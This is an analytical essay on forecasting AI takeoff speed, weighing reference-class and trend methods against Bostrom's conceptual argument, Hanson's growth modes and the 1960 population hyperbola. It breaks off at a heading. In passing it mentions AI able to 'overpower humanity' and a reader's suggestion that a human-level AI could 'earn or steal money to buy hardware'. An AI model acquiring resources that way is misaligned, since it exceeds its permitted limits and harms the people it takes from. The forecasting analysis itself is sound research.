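# Forecasting AI takeoff speed: reference classes and measured trends compared with conceptual arguments

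## What takeoff speed means, and two ways to forecast it

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a human to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff speed is how much calendar time that transition takes. It is separate from timelines, the forecasters' term for when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI as late as 2070 and still expect takeoff to take only a month.

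Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters have to estimate its speed indirectly. Some look at past transitions that seem similar and at measurable trends in AI. Others reason from what intelligence is and how a machine might improve itself, using few or no statistics. The best-known reasoning of this kind is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter definition that requires machines to outperform humans at every task.

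Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ on how large the gap must be. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of simulation-based forecasts, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Bostrom's threshold was much higher. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of how people use the word, he timed takeoff from a roughly human-level system to a "strongly" superintelligent one, whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present humanity combined.

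Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Speed determines how long governments, companies and the public have to respond once human-level AI exists. They could react to each new system and test it before building a stronger one if takeoff lasted decades, but would have to rely on plans they had already made if it lasted days.

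Other writers use the same labels for different lengths of time. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord say a fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Bostrom would call takeoffs of six months and five years both moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

### Where the clock starts and stops

People can easily clear up a disagreement over labels by giving a number, but disagreement over the end points is a more serious problem because two people can give the same number and mean different periods.

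In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from a point well before human-level AI. He started the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stopped it when AI could do the same for every such task. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes some of a plumber's work. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary workflow changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

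Davidson admitted that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could reach a 5% threshold, and AI might already have transformed the world by the time it reached 50%. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so he estimated that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins. He chose this interval because he thought the bigger disagreement was about the climb to human level from AI that is still below it but already has a huge impact. His simulations of that climb gave a median of about three years, and he separately guessed that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Davidson therefore has two answers within one framework, at least a factor of three apart, and either could be reported as "the"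 speed of takeoff.

People mix these intervals up. For example, Sarma and colleagues at one point describe Davidson's model as covering the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Bostrom asked about that interval, but Davidson had said explicitly that it was not his focus. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, which human researchers then checked.

More recent forecasters define the start of takeoff by how much AI research an AI can do. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR,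 a group that measures what AI systems can do, defines takeoff as starting later, at the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can do all of AI research without people. The AI Futures Project therefore counts the time between these two milestones as takeoff, while METR counts it as part of the timeline before takeoff.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms, which she says biases forecasts of takeoff. People who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder sort of AGI in mind, and starting the clock at a weaker system makes the measured takeoff longer, even if AI develops on exactly the same schedule. Cotra would rather measure takeoff by its effects on physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such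 as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. This avoids arguments about what counts as "super", but it doesn't directly measure AI's capabilities, which could increase greatly for some time before they had much effect on factories and laboratories.

Takeoff may not have a sharp start or end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument there does not depend on exact thresholds. He also allows that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. Some uncertainty about the end points is tolerable when forecasting a long takeoff, but if takeoff lasts only days, the uncertainty about when human-level AI arrived would probably be larger than the length of the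 takeoff itself.

### Duration and continuity

"Slow" and "fast" also have a second meaning, which has caused a good deal of confusion. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing at about 19% a year, which is extremely rapid by historical standards. His definition depends on whether the world goes through a period of very fast growth before growth becomes faster still. It doesn't specify how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence.

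A curve can be smooth and still become nearly vertical. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After ten doublings, in just under two years, the measure has risen about a thousandfold without ever jumping, and the tenth doubling took about 17 hours. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance that lands well above the line of past progress, and researchers measure its size by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI could also jump at the start of takeoff and then improve slowly for decades.

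Davidson used this distinction on Planned Obsolescence in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander was reassured because each of OpenAI's language models had improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and did not particularly expect that to change. But he expected AI to take less than a year to go from matching a human expert in AI research to being able to easily overpower humanity, because a company that had trained the expert-level AI could run enough copies to multiply its research workforce by 100,000. If he is right about the workforce, a long record of smooth progress is poor evidence that the transition will take long.

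A smooth takeoff may finish sooner than a sharp one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that when progress is smooth, fairly good AI speeds up work on better AI all along the way, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. A commenter there described a hypothetical case in which superintelligence needs only a training run of 10³⁴ operations and the first AI to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³. Takeoff might be a long way off in this case, because companies could take a very long time to reach either figure. It would still be smooth and short, because the figures differ only by a factor of about 3.3, which companies would cover in eight to ten months at the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth in training compute that Sarma and colleagues report.

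Another commenter doubted that any pair of opposites could describe takeoff speed clearly, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter proposed naming a start point and an end point, then giving the length of time between them.

### The outside view and the inside view

The two ways of forecasting takeoff are called the inside view and the outside view, terms from psychology that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo discussed in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone taking the inside view forecasts a case from its own details, such as the plan, the resources and the obstacles in sight, while someone taking the outside view forecasts it from how similar cases turned out. They argued that people strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios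 are too optimistic.

Their example was one of Kahneman's own failures. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, when they had written a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months, according to the passage from the 1993 paper that *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, what had happened to other teams that had started from nothing and reached the same stage. After a long silence, Fox said that about 40% had never finished. He could not think of any team that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

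The team carried on regardless. The book took about eight more years, and no school ever used it. Fox's written guess had been similar to everyone else's. According to Kahneman in *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own project.

Kahneman called the forecast's accuracy in this one case a fluke and did not think the eight years proved anything. Fox's informal survey also fell well short of scientific standards. Kahneman's case for the outside view was only that the record of well-chosen similar cases will show roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off.

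Reference-class forecasting turns this into a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar in kind to the new one, and finds the distribution of their outcomes. For the textbook, the class was teams writing a curriculum from scratch, of which 40% failed and the rest took seven to ten years. This distribution gives a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for what is particular to the case. Kahneman's team was a little below average, so its forecast should have been a little worse than the baseline. In Kahneman's other example, a forecaster guessing the height of a woman in New York starts with the average for women in the city, then raises the estimate on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

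Takeoff is a much harder case for this procedure. Fox could recall several teams that had attempted nearly the same task, but there have been no earlier takeoffs, so the class has to consist of something else, such as past accelerations in economic growth or the years machines took to go from beginner to champion at particular games. The adjustment is also unlikely to be small, because AI that does AI research would be improving its own ability to do that research. The textbook story is only a limited guide to which way an inside view will err. Illness, divorce and bureaucracy delayed the book, and unforeseen trouble could also prolong a takeoff. But an unforeseen breakthrough could shorten a takeoff, whereas it is hard to think of one that would have greatly shortened the work on the textbook.

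Hardly anyone uses one view alone. Bostrom's argument is mostly conceptual, but he used historical evidence where he had it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to his book, summarises his chapter as judging organisations hard to improve, partly because the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year despite all its effort. For computer hardware, he relied on Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips. The AI Futures Project starts with a measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but has to fill in much of the rest of its model with what its forecasters call intuitive guesses.

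Choosing a reference class also involves theory. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that anyone who had extrapolated the technological progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, unless they had foreseen the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson reads economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, and on that reading another sharp acceleration would have precedents. Someone who starts from the 1960s instead finds that growth has slowed despite the personal computer and the internet, and may conclude that AI will not produce a takeoff at all. Both take the outside view, but they disagree about whether AI should be classed with the industrial revolution or with the personal computer, and growth figures alone aren't enough to settle that.

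## Bostrom's argument for a fast or moderate takeoff

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about fifty years older than Bostrom's book. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument doesn't settle whether the explosion would take a week or a century.

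In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the step that matters most for speed, proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of AI improves on the last by at least as large a proportion as before, and intelligence explodes as long as the generations follow one another quickly enough. As evidence, Chalmers compared an average person with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

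In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the problem as one of returns on investment. He asked how much more thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own mind. Bostrom addresses much the same question in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*.

### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's argument starts from this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

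Bostrom expresses the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. Dividing the effort by the resulting improvement gives the recalcitrance, so the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. Bostrom's forecast comes from his beliefs about the values of optimization power and recalcitrance near human-level intelligence.

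Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may well be low around human level, because several easy ways of making an AI more capable could become available at once. He expects optimization power to rise, at first because people put more money and talent into a promising system, and later because the system does the work of improving itself.

Bostrom admits that history offers no precedent for a transition as large and quick as a fast or moderate takeoff, so he puts the base rate at zero. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one.

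Katja Grace, the researcher who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, thought Bostrom moved past the base rate too quickly. She suggested asking how often people had seen effort rising and resistance falling in some field, as Bostrom does in AI, without an explosion following. The historical record is strong evidence against him if that has happened often, but it provides little evidence about AI if AI is the first such case. Bostrom did not look for such cases, so readers can't tell from his chapter which is true.

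### Overhangs

An overhang is a stock of resources that an AI could exploit as soon as it became good enough. Bostrom thinks there may be a hardware overhang, meaning that when someone writes human-level software, enough computers may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. If the program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. Scaling up would cost far more if the program already needed a supercomputer. Bostrom estimates that buying more machines might add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and custom chips one or two more.

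There could also be a content overhang, a body of knowledge that people have written down but AI has not yet absorbed. Bostrom imagines a distant successor to TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. The successor would read as fast as TextRunner but with the understanding of a ten-year-old. Within a few weeks it would master everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent, even if nobody could improve its algorithms.

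Grace doubted that these resources would still be unused, because developers use whatever helps and an AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to benefit from more computers or more text. She asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. One reader answered that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but conceded that this leaves unexplained why the ability to read would appear so suddenly. The same reader suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to buy hardware. That would help a tiny project much more than one with a government's budget.

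Grace was largely right about content. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still well below human level, so AI had absorbed most of this content before takeoff. Thorstad adds that humanity as a whole already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that these have improved its abilities only to a limited degree.

Her objection is weaker for hardware. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many copies on the same computers. Davidson's expectation of a research workforce 100,000 times larger depends on this kind of overhang. Developers can't use up the overhang in advance, because copies of a weaker model could not do the same work.

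Another of Grace's readers expected even bigger gains. The reader claimed that engineers often make a new program a thousand times faster after they get it working, and that a rich backer could buy a thousand times more hardware. Together these would give a millionfold gain in about two years without any self-improvement. Grace asked where the figures came from and why engineers would not have done most of this work earlier. The reader replied by describing experiences with database and matrix programming, which show that such gains happen but not that they would still be available for the first human-level AI.

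Grace also pointed out that overhangs are one-off events. Ten thousand extra copies could greatly speed up the first months of takeoff, but further growth would have to come from new hardware or better software.

### A late insight and a narrow human range

Recalcitrance could also be very low if human-level AI required only one more idea. Bostrom suggests that once someone found that idea, AI might jump directly from below human level to far above it.

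Progress might also be hidden until late. Bostrom imagines an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised tricks and one that reasons generally. The system always gives the better of their two answers. As long as the general reasoner is worse, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system starts improving as quickly as the general reasoner, with no increase in effort.

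People may also overlook progress below human level because they treat "village idiot" and "Einstein" as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, an argument Bostrom quotes from Yudkowsky. On the scale of all possible minds, the two are nearly indistinguishable. An AI could pass the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee while everyone still called it dumb, then go from below the dullest human to above the most brilliant in about a month. Bostrom adds that building an AI as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving it from there until it is much smarter than any human.

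Grace answered that hidden progress and a human-centred scale explain how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason for it to be low. A late insight would give a reason, but she thought this rarely happens on a large scale and that one could tell the same story about any project. Thorstad thought the late-insight argument restates what Bostrom hoped to prove, because Bostrom offers no evidence that AI is one idea away from superintelligence.

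Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned the claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range in a review of the book. He argued that elephants have larger brains than mice without being superintelligent by comparison, and that nobody knows enough about what makes Einstein smarter than the village idiot to say how hard it would be to get from one to the other, or to go further. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger replied that a single generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, so engineers who can plan and design should be able to go much further.

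Bensinger's point is decent evidence that the biological difference between Einstein and other people is small. But an AI developer would still have to work out which changes to make, and that could take years even if they turned out to be minor.

The narrow range of human intelligence also supports Bostrom's conclusion less than it seems to, because his takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, far above Einstein. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, describes the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, an AI could pass through the human range in a month and still have most of the takeoff ahead of it. Bostrom's comparison of building times doesn't imply a short takeoff either. AI research began in the 1950s, so a takeoff could last for decades and still be quicker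 than the work that led up to it. People can at least check how quickly machines pass through the human range, using games and other tasks that machines have already mastered.

### Crossover

Bostrom divides the effort going into improving an AI into three parts: the AI's own work, the work of the project building it, and useful work by the rest of the world. At first the AI contributes very little. Crossover is the point where it contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability also adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain.

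Effort would probably grow before crossover too. A project with a human-level AI would attract investment, hire more researchers and buy more computers, and it could grow especially fast if its success surprised the world. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence.

Grace accepted that a promising project would attract more effort, but said the argument needs some idea of how much more. Projects attract more effort all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. To show how weak the feedback can be, she supposed that Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement arrives only 0.05% faster. Google's products would have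 to take over far more of its employees' thinking and daily lives before a 10% improvement in those products made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

Grace also used renewable energy to test whether extra funding speeds up a technology. Government funding in developed countries rose steeply around the start of the 1980s, but she saw surprisingly little effect in the measures of progress she found, some of which followed almost straight lines. A reader replied that the cost of sequencing a human genome had responded to funding as Bostrom would expect. Two technologies with opposite results are too few to support a general rule, and Grace said she had not looked further into the energy data.

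A project could also grow very fast without reaching crossover. If other companies' AI systems improved at the same time, the outside world's contribution would grow too, and the project might still get most of its new ideas and equipment from others. Brundage reports a related objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson could not see how one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

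This is a serious problem for the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind, but less of one for a short takeoff. If AI systems at many companies were doing most AI research and sharing the benefits, AI as a whole would already be driving its own improvement, without any single system needing to reach crossover.

### How feedback changes the length of takeoff

The effect of feedback is easier to see with some simple mathematics. Let I be the AI's intelligence. Suppose that optimization power grows as Iᵃ and recalcitrance as Iᵇ. Bostrom's equation then becomes:

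dI/dt = Iᵃ / Iᵇ = Iᵃ⁻ᵇ

If doubling the AI's intelligence doubles the effort it puts into improving itself, then a = 1. If each unit of improvement takes the same effort however intelligent the AI is, then b = 0. As the AI gets smarter, improvement gets harder if b is positive and easier if b is negative. The table starts at I = 1, with time in years and intelligence initially rising at one unit per year.

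| Exponent (a − b) | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to double from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 years | 999 years | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 61 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 0.99 years | 0.999 years | 3.7 days |

Growth is exponential when the exponent is 1, so every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if the exponent is below 1, and less time if it is above 1. With an exponent above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, called a singularity. With an exponent of 2, I = 1/(1 − t), so the singularity comes after exactly one year.

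The exponent determines the shape of the curve, and the length of takeoff also depends on how fast growth starts. If intelligence initially rose at a tenth of a unit per year, every time in the table would be ten times longer. An AI with an exponent of 2 would then take 9.9 years to reach 100, about twice as long as the AI in the table with an exponent of 1.

Bostrom works through a case of his own in a box in the chapter. Before crossover, people supply a constant amount of effort, c, and the AI's capacity doubles every 18 months. He calls this roughly in line with the history of computer hardware and software. For constant effort to keep producing doublings, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI, or exponential growth. Bostrom then lets the AI add effort equal to its own intelligence, while recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way:

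dI/dt = (c + I)I

At crossover the AI's contribution equals c, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling of capacity takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after crossover, and the singularity arrives at 18 months. In terms of the table, the growth exponent starts at 1 and approaches 2 as the AI's effort outgrows everyone else's.

Takeoff in Bostrom's example is short only because he assumes both that the AI adds to the effort and that improvement keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stayed level after crossover, the thousandfold rise would take about 13.5 years, even with the AI putting all its intelligence into improving itself. If recalcitrance kept falling but the AI contributed nothing, the rise would take about 15 years.

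Bostrom wrote that his two boxed scenarios, this one and a simpler one with constant recalcitrance, "are intended for illustration only". He claimed that the feedback loop strongly tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. He also expected growth to slow as the AI approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. Even the faster scenario is a moderate takeoff by his definition, and it leaves out the time between human level and crossover.

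### Whether improvement gets harder

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the same equation to reach the opposite conclusion. He let the AI's effort rise in proportion to its intelligence, as Bostrom did, but let recalcitrance rise in proportion too. The two effects cancel as intelligence grows, and growth approaches a straight line. If Bostrom's boxed example followed this pattern from crossover, the thousandfold rise would take about 2,100 years. Benthall expected recalcitrance to rise because an AI would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

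Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance several times, although Benthall said that he does not mention it. Bostrom expected whole brain emulations (software copies of human brains) to become harder to improve once programmers had removed the obvious inefficiencies. He also thought a fast takeoff could happen with moderately rising recalcitrance if effort rose quickly enough. The equation allows this, but in the table, raising b from 0 to just 0.5 while a stays at 1 increases the time to reach 100 from 4.6 years to 18.

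Benthall then tried to show that recalcitrance must be high for one important skill, prediction. He modelled an AI that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, and considered four ways it might predict better:

- **Accuracy.** The AI can apply the rule more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find faster algorithms, but its hardware sets a limit.
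- **Prior beliefs.** It has no intelligent way to improve the beliefs it starts with, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
- **Data.** Better data would help, but the AI has to get it from the outside world.

Benthall concluded that an AI could not improve its predictions much just by rewriting its own code. He did not rule out an intelligence explosion, since he had no estimate of how hard it would be to get more data or hardware.

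An AI could start far below the limits Benthall describes and improve a great deal before it came near them. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most real problems, so practical systems use approximations that could leave a lot of room for improvement. Bostrom also never required the AI to improve through code alone. Benthall's model does show that an AI would eventually need more hardware and data, and obtaining these may take much longer than updating software.

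Bostrom's example used Moore's law to suggest that capacity had been doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objected, citing economists' estimate that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concluded that hardware had become more recalcitrant. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection in an endnote, where he accepted that Moore's law itself had relied on growing investment. He suggested that an 18-month doubling time per unit of effort was more plausible once software advances were included, but he did not measure those advances.

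Whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on the unit used to measure progress. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, each doubling became 18 times harder, but adding any fixed number of transistors became about 165,000 times easier. Bostrom's equation uses fixed units, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell as about I⁻⁰·⁸, compared with I⁻¹ in his example. With a = 1, the exponent would be 1.8 and growth would still be faster than exponential.

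This doesn't make Bostrom's example sound, because the example assumes that an AI with twice as many transistors does twice as much research. Thorstad's objection to that assumption is stronger. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

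But measured performance also depends on the choice of unit. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score about ten times the opponent's. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Nothing about chess makes either rating points or odds the better measure of intelligence. The important question for takeoff is how much an improvement in AI speeds up further AI research, which researchers can try to estimate without choosing a general scale of intelligence.

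Thorstad argues more broadly that rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over eight billion. This is a good reason not to extend an accelerating curve indefinitely. But a takeoff requires growth to last only until AI is far beyond human ability, and Thorstad does not estimate where AI progress would level off.

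### Intelligence as a single number

In a review, Davis accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as a well-defined quantity with a single value that could grow without limit. Bensinger replied that Bostrom used a single number only as a simplification. Bostrom says in an endnote that a mind's abilities could be represented in many dimensions. Bensinger preferred Chalmers's version of the argument, which relies on programming ability. If AI systems can write better AI systems than people can, and better programming ability tends to come with better reasoning of other kinds, those abilities should grow too unless something prevents it.

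This version does not need a general measure of intelligence, but it does not settle how fast takeoff would be. Bensinger lists several questions that would still need answers, including whether programming ability would improve in accelerating cascades or repeatedly stall, whether other abilities would keep up, and whether all this would happen over decades, months or hours.

Bensinger defended the use of vague quantities with a story about a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing. The merchant notices that good ideas lead to better ones and predicts that, if writing spreads, society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The prediction is crude but basically right. However, such reasoning gives little information about duration, because the merchant could not have known whether the great acceleration was fifty or five thousand years away.

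Davis had also argued that running faster only saves time. Bensinger replied that saving time could be enormously important. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. The millionfold figure comes from Bostrom's comparison of electronic components with neurons, and is a physical possibility rather than an estimate of how fast the first human-level AI would run. Bensinger accepted that if a discovery needed a new particle accelerator, the time and resources to build it might matter more than the AI's thinking speed.

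### Conditions for a fast takeoff

Bostrom's reasoning establishes conditions under which takeoff would be short. If an AI's research effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and improvement doesn't get harder, intelligence grows at least exponentially. If improvement also gets easier, the growth rate keeps rising until something stops it. Neither result depends on how the AI works.

Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. The same rise would take a year if intelligence doubled about every 37 days, and a day if it doubled about every two hours and 25 minutes. Bostrom mentions doubling times of seconds in some scenarios, but he gives no measurements showing that any of these rates is more likely than the others.

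Bostrom also does not measure what share of its own improvement a human-level AI would contribute, or how much faster research would go if the AI became twice as capable, and he does not know how quickly improvement would become harder. These quantities determine the exponent and the starting rate. The size of any overhang would determine the size of the AI's initial boost.

The distance to strong superintelligence is also unknown, and how much it matters depends on the exponent. Suppose it takes a millionfold rise in intelligence instead of a thousandfold one. With an exponent of 2, this adds less than nine hours to the time in the table. With an exponent of 1, the time rises from 6.9 years to 13.8, and with an exponent of 0.5 it rises from 61 years to almost 2,000.

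## The long history of economic growth as a reference class

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the history of economic growth. For most of human history, the world economy took many thousands of years to double, but it now takes about two decades. Growth sped up enormously at least twice, with the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and human-level AI might cause a similar speedup.

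Bostrom later puts the base rate of a fast or moderate takeoff at zero, judging by how long these two revolutions lasted. Robin Hanson instead looked at how much faster the economy grew after each one.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson gives each of his growth modes its own steady rate of growth. He used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time. De Long started from estimates of population and worked out income per person from how fast the population was growing. Hanson fitted three modes to these figures:

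| Mode | Time for the world economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of about nine days, and dividing it by 144 gives about 16 days. He also got about two weeks by comparing hunting with the evolution of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

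A forecast of the next speed-up based on this history is much less precise than it looks, because two transitions give only two speed-up factors, 144 and 246. If the next factor comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. It therefore has only a one-in-three chance of falling between 144 and 246, and the same chance of falling below 144, perhaps far below. Brain growth supplies a third factor only if it belongs in the same series as economic output, and Hanson says the two aren't directly comparable.

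The factors also depend on the formula that joins the modes. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but his preferred formula treats this as the middle of a long, slow transition from farming to an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years, a rate nobody has ever observed. A simpler formula, which adds the modes together, needs four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it makes the last two speed-ups only about 15-fold and fourfold, and the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. Whether the forecast is for doubling in weeks or in years therefore depends heavily on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one transition or two.

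Recent growth is evidence against Hanson's preferred formula. He estimated that the industrial mode would overtake the older ones in 2020, when the formula implies that the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years. But the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Applied to this doubling time, Hanson's two factors would give a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

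In Hanson's illustration of the transition, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, puts the change at under five years. Even with doublings every two weeks, the transition would therefore take a few years, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. This estimate depends on Hanson's assumption that the new mode would blend with industry as gradually as industry blended with farming. The transition would be sharper if the new mode mostly replaced industry, as farming mostly replaced hunting.

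### A single accelerating curve

Other researchers fit the whole of history with one curve. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did this in the 1960 population forecast that Thorstad used as a warning against extending accelerating curves. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the population's growth rate had risen in proportion to its size. Growth of this kind follows a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half of the time remaining until the singularity, the date when the curve reaches infinity. They put the singularity at 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years.

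The forecast did surprisingly well for decades. In 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the population was slightly ahead of the forecast, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure from the forecast at around 2000. By 2020, the 1960 formula gave about 27 billion people, but the actual population was under eight billion.

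Forecasters learned almost nothing new when the date passed last month, because the forecast had clearly failed years earlier. That failure shows that a curve can match two thousand years of data, stay accurate for another three decades, and then go badly wrong within a generation. But to conclude that growth can never accelerate again, forecasters would need to know why it had been accelerating and why it stopped.

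In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defends hyperbolas as models that hold over a limited range. Few people who use them expect a real quantity to become infinite, and a hyperbola may fit for only a short time while the quantity grows by many orders of magnitude. This defence is reasonable, but a forecaster still needs to know where the range ends. For world population, it ended at about six billion people.

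### More people, more ideas

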